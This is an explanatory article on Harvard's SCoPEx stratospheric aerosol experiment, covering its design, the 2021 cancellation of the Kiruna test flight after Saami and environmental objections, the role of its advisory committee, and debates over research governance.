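# Harvard's cancelled SCoPEx experiment as a precedent for restraint in AI research

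## What was SCoPEx designed to test?

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, was a Harvard University plan to release a small amount of reflective particles from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how they behaved. A test flight of the balloon equipment was planned for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, but it did not go ahead after Indigenous and environmental groups objected. In March 2024 Harvard announced that the project had ended, before the team had released any particles. Writers on artificial intelligence cite the case as evidence that public pressure can restrain research on a powerful technology.

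Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. It often appears in the literature as solar radiation management or modification (SRM). SCoPEx concerned one form of it, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which would spread fine reflective particles in the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above the weather.

The idea comes from volcanoes. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 17 million tons of sulphur dioxide, and average temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell the following year by roughly one degree Fahrenheit, or a little over half a degree Celsius (Gelles, 2024, *New York Times*). According to Parson and Keith (2024) in *Solar Geoengineering*, the gas oxidises over about a month, then quickly combines with water to form droplets of sulphuric acid, which scatter sunlight. A deployment would aim to reflect something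 like 1% of incoming sunlight. Particles at 20 km stay up for more than a year and a half, compared with a few days for particles released at the ground, so the same cooling takes about a hundredth of the mass at that altitude.

Even at 20 km the particles eventually fall out, so holding temperatures down would require replacing them continually. If the replacement stopped abruptly while greenhouse gases were still high, the warming that the particles had masked would happen quickly. Researchers call this termination shock. Raymond Pierrehumbert, an atmospheric physicist at Oxford who opposes even research on the technology, told Gelles that the rise could take as little as five to ten years.

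Moral hazard is the worry that the prospect of solar geoengineering weakens efforts to cut emissions. David Keith, one of the two scientists behind SCoPEx, lent that worry some support in 2013. He argued in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard scientist David Keith fosters the study and discussion of geoengineering* that if the technique lowered climate risk, a perfect world could "put a little less money into cutting emissions", though he also thought current spending on cuts was far too low. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker that helped to fund Harvard's work, listed weaker emissions cuts among its reservations. It also noted that talk of geoengineering might instead make people take cuts more seriously, and its grant plans included studies of which effect occurs in practice in the United States, Germany and India.

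### What the models could not settle

Frank Keutsch, a Harvard professor of chemistry and atmospheric science, was the principal investigator. Keith, an applied physicist who also taught public policy, had worked on geoengineering since the early 1990s. They disagreed about where the research should lead. Keith told Gelles that he would vote to begin solar geoengineering if there were a global referendum tomorrow. Keutsch compared it with opiates, which treat the symptom, can lead to addiction and cause withdrawal when people stop taking them.

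They shared a dissatisfaction with the evidence, nearly all of which came from computer simulations. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and in 2014 the boxes of a high-resolution global model were 30 to 60 km across, according to *Field experiments on solar geoengineering* (Keith, Duren and MacMartin, 2014). Models represent anything smaller than a box with a simplified formula, called a parameterisation. Aerosol particles form and merge at far smaller scales. O'Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, trace part of the disagreement between models to these formulas, because small differences in particle size change where the particles travel and how much light they reflect.

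*Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment* (Dykema, Keith and colleagues, 2014), the first full design of the experiment, shows why droplet size matters so much. Small droplets have a large combined surface, where reactions that lead to ozone loss take place. Large droplets fall out sooner and give less cooling per kilogram. Which size predominates depends on how the vapour condenses in the first milliseconds and how fast the plume then thins out.

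SCoPEx's other main purpose was to study ozone chemistry. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that do not destroy ozone. On cold sulphate droplets they react to form compounds that sunlight easily splits, and the freed chlorine atoms destroy ozone and become chlorine monoxide. The speed of these reactions is very sensitive to temperature, water vapour and droplet surface area. Laboratory chambers reproduce the reactions badly because gases and particles interact with the walls and artificial light does not match the full solar spectrum.

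When Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) announced the project in 2019, Keutsch explained its aim by saying in the school's *Harvard Project to Address Uncertainties in Solar Geoengineering* that he was concerned current models make the technique "look too good". By then the team also wanted to measure small-scale turbulence, which may limit how fast the stratosphere mixes.

### The experiment, step by step

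In the 2014 design, a balloon would lift a propeller-driven gondola to about 20 km, early enough to create a plume before dawn. The gondola would travel at about one metre per second for some 1,000 seconds, releasing sulphuric acid, water or both into the propellers' wake and leaving a trail about a kilometre long. The wake would mix the material into the surrounding air, and the trail's radius would grow from about 20 m to the order of 100 m, after which the trail would spread only slowly.

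The gondola would then turn back and cross the plume repeatedly. The operators would find the plume with lidar, which sends out laser pulses and locates particles by the light they return. On each pass, an optical counter would sort particles between 0.06 and 1 micrometre by size, while other sensors measured ozone, water vapour and the chlorine compounds. The team planned to mark the released water with a heavy form of hydrogen to tell plume air from ordinary air. The measurements had to continue for more than 24 hours because the chemistry follows the daily cycle of ultraviolet light.

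Dykema and colleagues simulated a mild disturbance and found that hydrogen chloride would drop by only 8% in the first twelve hours, which would be hard to distinguish from natural fluctuation. Chlorine monoxide gave a much clearer signal, rising by 45% in the first eight hours and by about 100% during the second day.

The team later changed the material. Its research group at Harvard, the Keutsch Group, wrote on its website that it planned to start with calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone, and to release between 100 g and 2 kg of it. The plume would still be a kilometre long, but the group gave its diameter as 100 m, whereas the 2014 design gave 100 m as the radius. After the release, the group planned to measure changes in particle density, air chemistry and scattered light.

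Sulphate depletes ozone and heats the stratosphere, and early research suggested that calcium carbonate would do less of both. But calcium carbonate does not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knew how it would react there. Parson and Keith raise a more basic doubt about whether solid particles of any kind can be dispersed without quickly clumping together.

SCoPEx would have left many questions unanswered. O'Loughlin and Visioni, who favour such experiments under certain conditions, accept that the experiments cannot resolve most large-scale uncertainties, such as the effect on monsoons, which still has to be studied with global models. Dykema and colleagues acknowledged the same limit for changes in atmospheric circulation, and noted that particles released behind an aircraft might develop differently from those released behind a slow balloon. The experiment would have improved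 some components of the models, but it could not have shown whether SAI was safe.

### How small was the release?

The team argued that SCoPEx was safe because it would release so little material. The figures below compare the planned releases with those from an ordinary flight, a proposed test large enough to detect a response in the climate, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

| Release | Material | Mass | Source |
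|---|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx, one plume (2014 design) | Sulphuric acid | 0.5 kg | Dykema and colleagues |
| SCoPEx (later plan) | Calcium carbonate | 0.1 to 2 kg | Keutsch Group |
| One six-hour transatlantic flight | Sulphuric acid | 180 kg | Dykema and colleagues |
| Climate response test, each year for ten years | Sulphur | 1 billion kg | Keith and colleagues |
| Pinatubo, 1991 | Sulphur dioxide | About 17 billion kg | Gelles |

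By that estimate, an airliner emits as much sulphuric acid in one minute as the 2014 design would have released in a whole plume. The climate response test is the experiment in the table closest to deployment, and Keith, Duren and MacMartin concede that it might not differ meaningfully from gradual deployment. It would use about a billion times as much sulphur each year as the one kilogram they allotted to SCoPEx. They also calculated that SCoPEx's effect on the planet's energy balance would be about 30 billion times smaller than the natural year-to-year variation in reflected sunlight.

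These numbers come from people who wanted the experiment to go ahead, but the margins are so wide that even a large error would not change the conclusion that the direct physical risk was very small. Most of that risk was the ordinary risk of flying heavy equipment under a balloon.

Many critics considered this irrelevant. Pasztor (2020) observed in *An important opportunity to engage with SAI research governance* that some of those concerned saw the experiment chiefly as a first step on a "slippery slope" to deployment. The team answered that a deployment would most likely use aircraft, and that scaling up the balloon method would be prohibitively expensive. This addressed the concern about hardware, but not the one about knowledge and momentum. The whole purpose of SCoPEx was to make predictions about SAI more reliable, which could make a government more willing to use it, or just as easily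 deter it if Keutsch was right about the models.

### Two kinds of flight

The flight planned for Kiruna was a platform test and would have carried no particles or equipment for releasing them. According to the Keutsch Group, it was meant to check the winch and propellers that steered the gondola, along with the power, data, navigation and communication systems. Few propelled balloons had ever flown in the stratosphere, and the group had no access to details of those that had. The flight would otherwise have been routine. The group estimated that operators around the world launched more than 300 stratospheric balloons in 2019.

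The particle release would have come later, and only if the platform worked and Harvard's external advisory committee, set up in 2019, approved. The team had not chosen a site for it. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), all members of that committee, wrote that SCoPEx would have been the world's first outdoor SAI experiment, which is true of the particle release but not the platform test. The objectors in Sweden were therefore opposing a flight that involved almost nothing physically new but was important as preparation for the particle release.

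### From the 2014 design to Kiruna

Keith was developing the experiment with James Anderson, a Harvard atmospheric chemist, when he first described it in public. He told Harvard Magazine in 2013 that they would not go ahead without "some formal governmental approval and public funding". Dykema and colleagues repeated the pledge a year later, promising to proceed only with mostly public funding and after an independent risk assessment.

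Public money did not become the project's main source of funding. According to the Keutsch Group, hardware and operations were paid for with internal Harvard research funds allotted to Keith and Keutsch, along with money from Harvard's Solar Geoengineering Research Program, which relied on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave the programme $2.5 million over five years, under its heading of global catastrophic risks, and named Bill Gates, the Hewlett Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation as fellow founding funders. Scientific American also listed Alan Eustace, a former Google executive, among the backers. The programme refused anonymous gifts and, with narrow exceptions, money from donors whose wealth came mainly from fossil fuels. Still, the team had dropped a condition it had set itself, in a field where critics already distrusted private sponsors.

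SCoPEx was first planned for a site in the continental United States. In March 2017, Keith announced that design work had begun with World View Enterprises, an Arizona balloon company, and that he hoped for first flights in 2018, as reported in MIT Technology Review's *Harvard scientists moving ahead on plans for atmospheric geoengineering experiments*. By October, the plan was to launch from Tucson and release up to a kilogram of particles, according to APS's *Researchers debate whether global injection of aerosols can control global warming*.

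Opposition formed quickly. That November the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that monitors new technologies, published Geoengineering Monitor's *Current Geoengineering Attempts Briefing* (2017) on the Tucson plan. In October 2018 a coalition of Indigenous, farmers' and environmental groups published a manifesto against all geoengineering experiments, naming SCoPEx among those it wanted stopped. The announcement, Indigenous Environmental Network's *110 civil society organizations and popular movements demand an immediate stop* (2018), described the American projects as planned on traditional Indigenous territories. In a statement ending "We deny consent!", Tupac Enrique Acosta of Tonatierra, an Indigenous organisation in Arizona, likened SCoPEx to the arrival of Columbus's ships.

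The Arizona flight never happened because, according to Gelles, Keith could not find a partner to launch the balloon. Gelles does not connect this with the protests, so it would be a mistake to credit the manifesto with stopping the flight.

A lack of launch services still held up the experiment. The team next chose Raven Aerostar, an American balloon company, which later cancelled because it could no longer obtain launch services. The Keutsch Group then looked at several other American operators, but the pandemic and scheduling problems meant that none could offer a launch in early summer 2021 with a landing on solid ground, which the team needed to recover its equipment. The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs the Esrange launch site near Kiruna, could offer this. It had launched balloons there since 1974, and its analysis of past winds showed that suitable landings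 were possible in very thinly populated country throughout the summer. *Geoengineers inch closer to Sun-dimming balloon test* (Voosen, 2020) reported that on 15 December 2020 the Harvard scientists proposed to fly the following June.

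## How was the 2021 flight from Kiruna stopped?

The flight that the Harvard team proposed in December 2020 needed approval from both the project's advisory committee and the Swedish Space Corporation (SSC). The team had promised not to fly unless the committee formally recommended it. In Extrakt's *Disputed balloon experiment planned in Sweden*, Stefan Gustafsson, a strategic manager at SSC, explained that a no from the committee would stop the work immediately, but that after a yes SSC would still have to make its own decision. The Swedish government had no such role. Doyle (2020), in *Planned Harvard balloon test in Sweden stirs solar geoengineering unease*, reported that project officials did not think they needed any special approval from Sweden. Opponents could therefore stop the flight by persuading either the committee or SSC, neither of which was a government authority.

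### From the announcement to the cancellation

Within a week of the announcement, Hands Off Mother Earth (HOME), the coalition behind the 2018 manifesto, opposed the flight in *SCoPEx in Sweden* (2020). On 8 February 2021 eleven organisations, including Greenpeace Sweden, the ETC Group and the Indigenous Environmental Network, sent two nearly identical letters. In the first, published as Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* (2021), they asked three ministers to oppose SSC's involvement. In the second, they asked SSC's chief executive and chair to withdraw from the flight. The Harvard team had asked the committee to rule by 15 February, but it did not.

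The Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Indigenous Saami people in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, had not signed either letter. Its vice president, Åsa Larsson Blind, later said that the Council had known nothing about SCoPEx, or about geoengineering in general, until that month. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (Oksanen, 2023), the ETC Group and Tom Goldtooth alerted the Council. Goldtooth, the director of the Indigenous Environmental Network, also sat on the ETC Group's board and had worked against the earlier plan for Arizona. The Saami objection was therefore connected to the existing campaign, but it was still the Council's own. Larsson Blind described the reaction as instinctive, because the idea went against the Saami view that people should adapt to nature.

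On 24 February the Saami Council sent the advisory committee an open letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), and copied SSC and the government. Representatives of the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, Friends of the Earth Sweden and Greenpeace Sweden also signed it. The signatories called on both the committee and SSC to cancel the flight.

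On 31 March, the committee recommended that Harvard suspend all equipment flights in Sweden until it could give a final recommendation, based on public engagement there that included Indigenous people. The committee expected the suspension to delay the launch until 2022. The research team said the same day that it fully supported the recommendation. Also that day, SSC announced that it had decided, "in agreement with Harvard", not to conduct the flight planned for that summer, as Kahn and Levien (2021) reported in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*.

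### Who made the decision?

The committee and SSC gave different reasons. The committee wanted engagement that had not yet happened. In the longer extract from its statement in Swedes in the States, SSC said that SCoPEx fitted its mission well but that "the scientific community is divided regarding geoengineering", including over tests of the technology. A successful consultation in Sweden would have met the committee's condition but would not have removed the disagreement among scientists.

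It is hard to say which decision mattered more. If Gustafsson described the procedure correctly, the committee's recommendation was enough to stop the work, and SSC's refusal added little formally. But without SSC the team had no launch site, whatever the committee recommended. The announcements came on the same day, after discussions between the parties, so their order is very weak evidence of who decided first.

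There is no good evidence that the Swedish government acted to stop the flight, although some reports credited Sweden itself. *Sweden rejects pioneering test of solar geoengineering tech* (Goering, 2021) attributed the cancellation to the country's space agency, which is a separate body from SSC. The HOME campaign had every reason to publicise a ministerial decision, but it thanked only SSC in *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* (Geoengineering Monitor, 2021). The Saami Council had written to three ministries, but its *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down* described a joint decision by SSC and Harvard. Ministers may have privately told SSC, which the state owns, what they wanted, but nobody involved has reported this.

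### The objections and the replies

The Saami Council objected that nobody could judge the platform test apart from the particle release it prepared for. Niclas Hällström, director of the Swedish think-tank WhatNext?, likewise told Doyle that you can't "test the trigger of a bomb" and then say that it cannot do any harm. The Council did not claim that the test was dangerous in itself. Larsson Blind acknowledged to Kahn and Levien that its risks were limited, and the Council wrote that even the particle release might have little or no effect on its surroundings.

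The team replied that the flight would release nothing. Selena Wallace, who coordinated environmental research at Harvard's engineering school, added that a later release would not necessarily take place in Sweden. This was true, but it did not answer the objection, because the Keutsch Group itself presented the test as preparation for the release. The objectors were therefore right to connect the two flights. The bomb comparison assumes much more, however. The planned release was tiny, so the harm would have to come from a deployment that the experiment made more likely.

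The objectors' initial concerns were about SAI at full scale. The groups that wrote in February warned that it could disrupt monsoons and the food and water of two billion people in Asia and Africa, and pointed to the danger of termination shock. In the Council's letter, the signatories added the risk of weaponisation and the need for institutions that would function continuously for hundreds or thousands of years. The Saami Council's June letter to Harvard, *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project* (2021), attached the warning about monsoons to "in situ experiments made in the Arctic region" rather than to full-scale use. This is a mistake if it refers to anything like SCoPEx, since a couple of kilograms of dust could not disturb a monsoon.

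Supporters of research argued that serious risks were a reason to study the technology. Chris Field, who chaired a US National Academies committee that had just recommended a research programme of $100 million to $200 million, said research was the best way to find out whether the idea was good or bad. He thought it would be immensely valuable to learn that solar geoengineering was unworkable, as Doyle reported in *Indigenous peoples urge Harvard to scrap solar geoengineering project*. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution for Science, feared a hasty deployment by people who did not understand the consequences. He called stopping experiments that are themselves benign "a very dangerous precedent" in the Global Resilience Institute's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*.

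This reply works if bad results would discourage deployment. The February signatories doubted that they would. They thought that once the technology existed, powerful interests might use it regardless, and that it could not just be held in reserve as a "plan B". Judgments of the experiment depend heavily on which of these expectations one shares, and neither side had much evidence about how governments would behave.

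The objectors also cited a 2010 decision under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which they called a de facto moratorium on geoengineering. This was one of their weaker points because, as Doyle noted, the decision is not binding and exempts small-scale scientific studies.

Moral hazard mattered more in the campaign than the passages about drought might suggest. The February signatories called the political risk "the most pressing concern" and wrote that the real danger of the Kiruna plan was not the research itself. They argued that companies and governments that profit from fossil fuels were already using the prospect of SAI as an excuse for delay. They also warned SSC that taking part could damage both the company and Sweden's standing as a climate leader, a year before a major UN environmental conference in Stockholm. That warning was probably better suited to a Swedish state-owned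 company than to Harvard.

The project's representatives agreed that cutting emissions had to come first, as Sally Klimp, the advisory committee's executive coordinator, said in Kahn and Levien's *Indigenous Group Petitions Harvard to Shut Down Controversial Geoengineering Project*. But the worry was about what other people would do with the results, or with the fact that somebody was doing the research, rather than about the researchers' own priorities.

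The Council and its co-signatories also complained that Harvard itself had appointed the committee that would judge the experiment, that nearly all the members were US citizens or residents, and that none came from Sweden or was directly critical of the project. Keutsch described the committee as highly qualified and independent. Independence from the research team is valuable, but it is not the same as representing the people near the launch site or those whom a deployment would affect.

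The signatories were also troubled by the team's comments on the committee's draft plan for public engagement. The team had written that no single research project should have to answer whether deployment is ethical, who should decide on it, or whether anybody can govern it. The team argued that research would halt if those questions had to be answered first, and that other fields had never faced such a requirement. (Oksanen attributes this position to the draft plan, but the Council's letter shows that it came from the team's comments.) The signatories answered that SAI was different from other research because its risks were extraordinary. They wanted a more representative forum to settle the questions before any experiment.

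The team was surely right that a balloon experiment could not settle how the world should govern the climate, but no other forum was about to settle it either. In practice, the team and the Council disagreed about whether research should wait, and the Council's condition for going ahead was "full, global consensus". Oksanen, who is broadly sympathetic to the Council, thinks this condition may have been impossible to meet and could lead to the Council's exclusion from later discussions.

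### Would consultation have made a difference?

The complaint about consent was the most damaging one for Harvard, because the objectors were mostly right about the facts. The groups that wrote on 8 February saw no sincere process to secure free, prior and informed consent, the standard that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets for projects affecting them. The Council found it "remarkable" that the team had reached an agreement with SSC without, as far as it knew, talking to the government, Swedish researchers, civil society or the Saami. Keith disputed part of this, telling Kahn and Levien that the team had consulted Swedish researchers and the government, and stressing SSC's links with the state. But the offer to talk to the Council came only after the Council had raised its concerns.

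The Council turned down the offer. Larsson Blind explained that "a dialogue would be seen as a negotiation" and that a few adjustments to the plan would then appear to make the test acceptable. Keutsch said he deeply regretted the Council's decision not to hear from the team. Past experience helps explain the refusal. Oksanen writes that consultation with Indigenous peoples often means telling them what others have already decided, and that they have learned to say no early, before anyone can point to the money already spent. Cooper (2021), in *Sámi Council resistance to SCoPEX highlights the complex questions surrounding geoengineering*, gives the example of the Storheia wind farm in Norway, which went ahead despite objections about its effect on reindeer herding.

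*Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling*, a 1 April post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, made a sharper criticism. Its author wrote that every group he knew of that had praised the postponement opposed all research on solar geoengineering. He suspected that they demanded reasonable-sounding procedures that could go on forever because they would lose if they argued openly for a ban on research. The delay, he argued, would harm future victims of climate change, who had no voice in the debate.

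The HOME campaign confirmed the first part of this on the same day, declaring that research or deployment would affect so many people that no form of engagement "could give legitimate consent". It seems clear that no consultation would have satisfied the groups that stopped the flight. But the charge of bad faith is weak. The Council wrote in its opening paragraphs that there were no acceptable reasons for allowing SCoPEx "either in Sweden or elsewhere", and the post's author conceded that the activists did not hide their position. Expecting a refusal is also not a good excuse for not asking, because a right to consent is worth little if it applies only to people who are likely to agree.

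The author's other argument is harder to answer. He wrote that SCoPEx posed no greater risk to people in Sweden than to people in Swaziland, and asked why local voices should count for more. Sweden was the fifth least climate-vulnerable country on the index he used. The most vulnerable countries were in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and nobody had consulted their residents about the delay. Cooper, writing from a more sympathetic position, also found no settled answer to what consent means when a technology would affect everyone. It could mean a duty to inform and listen, which easily becomes a formality, or a partial transfer of the power to decide. If each of the affected peoples held a veto under the second reading, it is hard to see how any experiment could proceed.

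In 2020, Australian university researchers held an outdoor trial of cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef with Indigenous consent. They sprayed fine droplets of sea water into the air to try to make clouds reflect more sunlight and protect the coral from heat. The Manduburra, whom Oksanen describes as the traditional owners of the land and water, agreed to the trial beforehand, and a Manduburra observer took part. A representative welcomed a method that used "no chemicals" and might prevent bleaching. The ETC Group still condemned the trial as a risky breach of the moratorium, without mentioning the Manduburra's consent.

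Oksanen takes the contrast as evidence that Indigenous peoples can give or deny legitimacy to this kind of research. The contrast suggests that researchers can withstand opposition from campaigners more easily when the local Indigenous group supports them. It is weaker evidence that Harvard could have flown from Kiruna if it had asked the Saami. The Manduburra were considering a project that used sea water and might benefit their own reef, while the Saami would have been considering preparations for an experiment on a global technology, with no comparable local benefit.

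### The campaign widens

Oksanen's study is the most detailed account of how the alliance against the flight formed. It is a discourse analysis, a study of how language creates shared identities and opponents, and it draws on the open letters, other public sources and an 80-minute webinar from June 2021. Oksanen uses a framework from the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, in which groups with different interests come to see their demands as equivalent because they face a common adversary.

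The Saami and environmental organisations had clashed over wind farms on reindeer pasture and over the protection of wolves and lynx. Oksanen finds that they were able to set these disputes aside over SCoPEx because both could describe it as an attempt to master nature rather than live in harmony with it. The project's funding from Bill Gates and other wealthy donors also helped, because it fitted a story about elites who preferred a technical fix to cutting emissions.

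This is persuasive about what united the opponents, but speeches and letters cannot show why SSC or the committee acted as they did. Oksanen also goes too far in suggesting that the team avoided the Saami hoping they would not notice, because the team had announced the flight publicly six months ahead. As evidence that the committee knew of its obligations, Oksanen cites a promise in its mission statement to consult Indigenous leaders, but writes in a footnote that this version dates from June 2021 and that the Council's letter probably prompted the wording.

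In its 4 June letter to Harvard, the Council went beyond the Kiruna flight, asking for an end to the whole project and rejecting solar geoengineering "in any ecosystems anywhere". It also said that Indigenous protests had ended the earlier American flight, although the team gave practical reasons for the move. About 30 Indigenous organisations had signed the letter by the time the Council presented it at the webinar. Geoengineering Monitor's *Support Indigenous Peoples calling for Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx* (2021) put the number at over 35 by 8 July.

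The webinar featured some of the best-known figures in the climate movement, including Greta Thunberg, Bill McKibben and Vandana Shiva. The Canadian author Naomi Klein criticized Keith, whose carbon capture company had received early backing from a financier of Alberta's tar sands. She said that the promise of a technical fix gave such investors an excuse to keep extracting oil.

In reply to the letter, Klimp said the committee was designing "a public global dialogue" that would listen especially to marginalised and climate-vulnerable communities. Keith had already raised the possibility of moving the test to the United States, and Larsson Blind had answered that Indigenous peoples would oppose it wherever it went. By early 2022 Keith saw little chance of returning to Kiruna. "If it is Harvard against indigenous peoples, we can't proceed," he said in an interview that Oksanen quotes.

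## What did the advisory committee do, and why did the project end?

Harvard set up its advisory committee because no public body existed to judge the experiment. In 2019 the US government had neither a research programme on solar geoengineering nor a panel to weigh the social questions it raised, according to *Geoengineering is very controversial. How can you do experiments?* (Temple, 2019). Harvard's dean of engineering and vice provost for research appointed a search committee of three outsiders. They chose Louise Bedsworth, a former climate adviser to the governor of California, as chair, and she chose the other members. Keith accepted that people had reasonable concerns about independence, but said Harvard had made a good-faith effort to keep the committee several layers away from the researchers.

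Harvard SEAS announced eight committee members that July. They included Michael Gerrard, a law professor at Columbia; Robert Lempert, a policy researcher at RAND; Katharine Mach, then a climate scientist at Stanford; and Shuchi Talati, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Well before the Saami Council complained about the membership, Wil Burns, who co-directed a carbon removal institute at American University, pointed out that the committee included no outspoken critic of geoengineering. No one on it represented the public in New Mexico, where the team then planned to launch.

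Burns also thought Harvard should not have gone ahead before regulators had worked out what to do. Jane Flegal of Arizona State University asked whether private money was letting researchers proceed without public agreement. Jane Long, who had served on the search committee, answered that American climate politics was too dysfunctional for anyone to read the lack of public funding as a democratic decision against research. She was probably right, but that doesn't mean the public had agreed to the research.

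The committee advised the vice provost for research on whether the experiment should proceed and under what conditions. Mach told Temple that it could recommend changing, delaying or cancelling the project. Its recommendations were not binding, but the team had promised not to fly without the committee's approval, so the committee had a veto as long as the team kept that promise, as it did in March 2021.

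SCoPEx also had to satisfy Harvard's safety committee, federal aviation rules and the National Environmental Policy Act. Those checks mostly covered physical hazards and environmental effects. The advisory committee meant to consider moral hazard as well.

### The four reviews

The committee spent its first months deciding how to work. Mach (2020) then invited comments on the proposed scope and process until 31 July of that year. The framework had four parts: a financial review, a review of technical and scientific merit, a legal review and societal engagement. (The committee's final report counts five, because it separates engineering safety from scientific merit.)

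The committee's financial review covered who was paying for the project and whether anyone had a conflict of interest. The technical review covered the safety of the equipment, the importance and quality of the science, and how well the team managed its risks. The legal review covered compliance with the laws that applied to the flight. The committee produced reports and recommendations in all these areas, according to UC Santa Cruz, the university of its later co-chair Sikina Jinnah. *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* (Talati, 2024) acknowledges that some of this guidance went unused.

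Societal engagement took up much of the committee's time, and outsiders disagreed about whether it belonged in the process. Law scholars at UCLA welcomed the requirement in Legal Planet's *UCLA Law Faculty Weigh in on Solar Geoengineering Experiment at Harvard* (2020), describing engagement as a way for people whom a project may affect to influence decisions about it. SilverLining, an American non-profit that supports research on solar geoengineering, said in its *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment* that public engagement should not directly influence decisions on SCoPEx or any other small experiment. It wanted independent scientists to review the design, and a broader political process to deal with the effects of solar geoengineering on society.

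SilverLining's proposal is tidy and close to the research team's own position. But it would not have helped much in Kiruna, because the Saami Council did not dispute anything such a scientific review would have examined.

The committee got as far as writing guidelines for engagement. It advised researchers to start as early as possible, include social scientists while still designing the project, avoid assuming what communities would worry about, and plan how to respond to what they heard. SCoPEx had done little of this before 2021. The engagement in Sweden that the committee had asked for never took place, and Jinnah said that she and some other members would have needed to see more work on engagement before recommending that the project go ahead. So even if the team had found another launch site by 2023, it could not have counted on approval.

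### Disagreements inside and outside the committee

The committee's members at first disagreed about whether to consult the Saami about the platform test, a flight that would release nothing, according to Calma in *A controversial experiment to artificially cool Earth was canceled*. The majority decided that the test could go ahead without consultation if the review found no significant environmental concerns. After the Saami Council's letter arrived, the committee recommended suspending the flight until the public in Sweden had been heard.

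This is the best evidence that the objections changed the committee's decision. Before the letter, most members had roughly agreed with the research team, and the flight would not have significantly harmed the environment. Some members may have changed their minds for other reasons, but none has offered one publicly.

Gelles reported that the team and the committee afterwards blamed each other for what had happened. Talati called it "the moment of peak chaos", though she was not on the committee when it made the recommendation. She had left in January 2021 to work at the Department of Energy and returned as co-chair in April 2022. Several members complained that Keith belittled people who disagreed with him. Keith admitted he could be "abrasive and difficult".

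In their published accounts, the members wrote more about timing than about personalities. Bedsworth wrote in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that SCoPEx had existed, at least as a concept, for several years before Harvard created the committee. Outsiders saw the committee as an afterthought, or even accused Harvard of creating it to justify the project. The members could not influence early choices that might have benefited from outside review.

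Talati made the same criticism and added that SCoPEx was originally meant to be a domestic experiment. The committee was made up of American residents and set up when the team expected to fly from New Mexico. It had about two months to rule on a flight from Saami territory.

The committee and the team also struggled over which of them should lead public engagement. Bedsworth thought a committee's advice was not enough by itself, and that the researchers needed social scientists on the team, with as much standing as the engineers, to be able to act on it. A committee that runs the engagement ends up judging its own work, while researchers who run it have an obvious interest in the result. Leaving the question open was worse than either arrangement, since the committee had made engagement a condition of flying from Sweden.

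### The case against judging one project at a time

Ten members of the committee published their conclusions in August 2024 in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). They argued that standardised or centralised rules, set in advance, would reduce the tensions they had faced. They called governance at the level of a single experiment "extremely challenging" and recommended it only where nothing more standardised exists. Part of the difficulty was that the members had to invent their procedures while a team with a launch date waited for an answer.

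They proposed that a public body with the power to enforce decisions should take the lead, with an advisory board drawn from many interested groups and some international element. According to UC Santa Cruz, they considered the UN Environment Assembly a suitable international forum. Universities, non-profits and funders would develop and enforce their own standards, and privately funded projects would have to pass rigorous scientific review.

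The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. Jinnah and Dove (2025) write in *Solar radiation management* that governments at the Environment Assembly could not agree in 2019 even to commission an assessment of geoengineering. In 2024 they could not agree on a report about options for a public information repository. More than a year after the *Science* article, Talati (2025) wrote in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that no existing international body was able or willing to govern this research.

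Keith had raised another difficulty in 2019, when he told Temple that public science agencies generally evaluate proposals for safety and environmental impact, not for the intent behind the research, which was what made SCoPEx controversial. A central body would therefore need an unusual mandate to consider intent, or it would approve experiments like SCoPEx without considering what people objected to. Still, a standing body could begin consulting people before a team had chosen a site and hired a launch company.

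### Should the team have been less open?

Keith drew a different lesson from Kiruna, telling Gelles in 2024, "If we do this again, we won't be open in the same way." Bedsworth answered on Legal Planet that she feared exactly this. Without clear and predictable rules, she argued, researchers who had watched what happened to SCoPEx would become less transparent, and some geoengineering research would go "under the radar".

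Her other example was a test in Alameda, California, in which researchers sprayed sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier to study cloud brightening. The organisers had kept the plan quiet to avoid controversy, and the city council stopped the test in 2024 after learning about it. Bedsworth partly blamed the lack of genuine engagement. Talati warned in Atmos' *Shady Science* that secrecy would lead to "a much larger backlash down the road".

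Keith may well be right about the single flight. The team announced it so early that campaigners had time to alert the Saami Council, and a team that gave a week's notice might have launched its balloon. Keith did not say how much he would hold back, however, and "in the same way" could mean only a later announcement. Bedsworth and Talati are more concerned with what happens to the field if people discover scientists hiding experiments from them. Alameda supports their concern to some extent, but it is one case, and a ship moored in a city is much harder to keep quiet than a balloon over thinly populated country.

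### From suspension to abandonment

SCoPEx never flew after the 2021 cancellation. The researchers considered returning to a site in the United States, according to Talati, but never did. In spring 2023 Keith left Harvard after 13 years to lead a new programme at the University of Chicago on solar geoengineering, carbon removal and regional measures such as shoring up glaciers.

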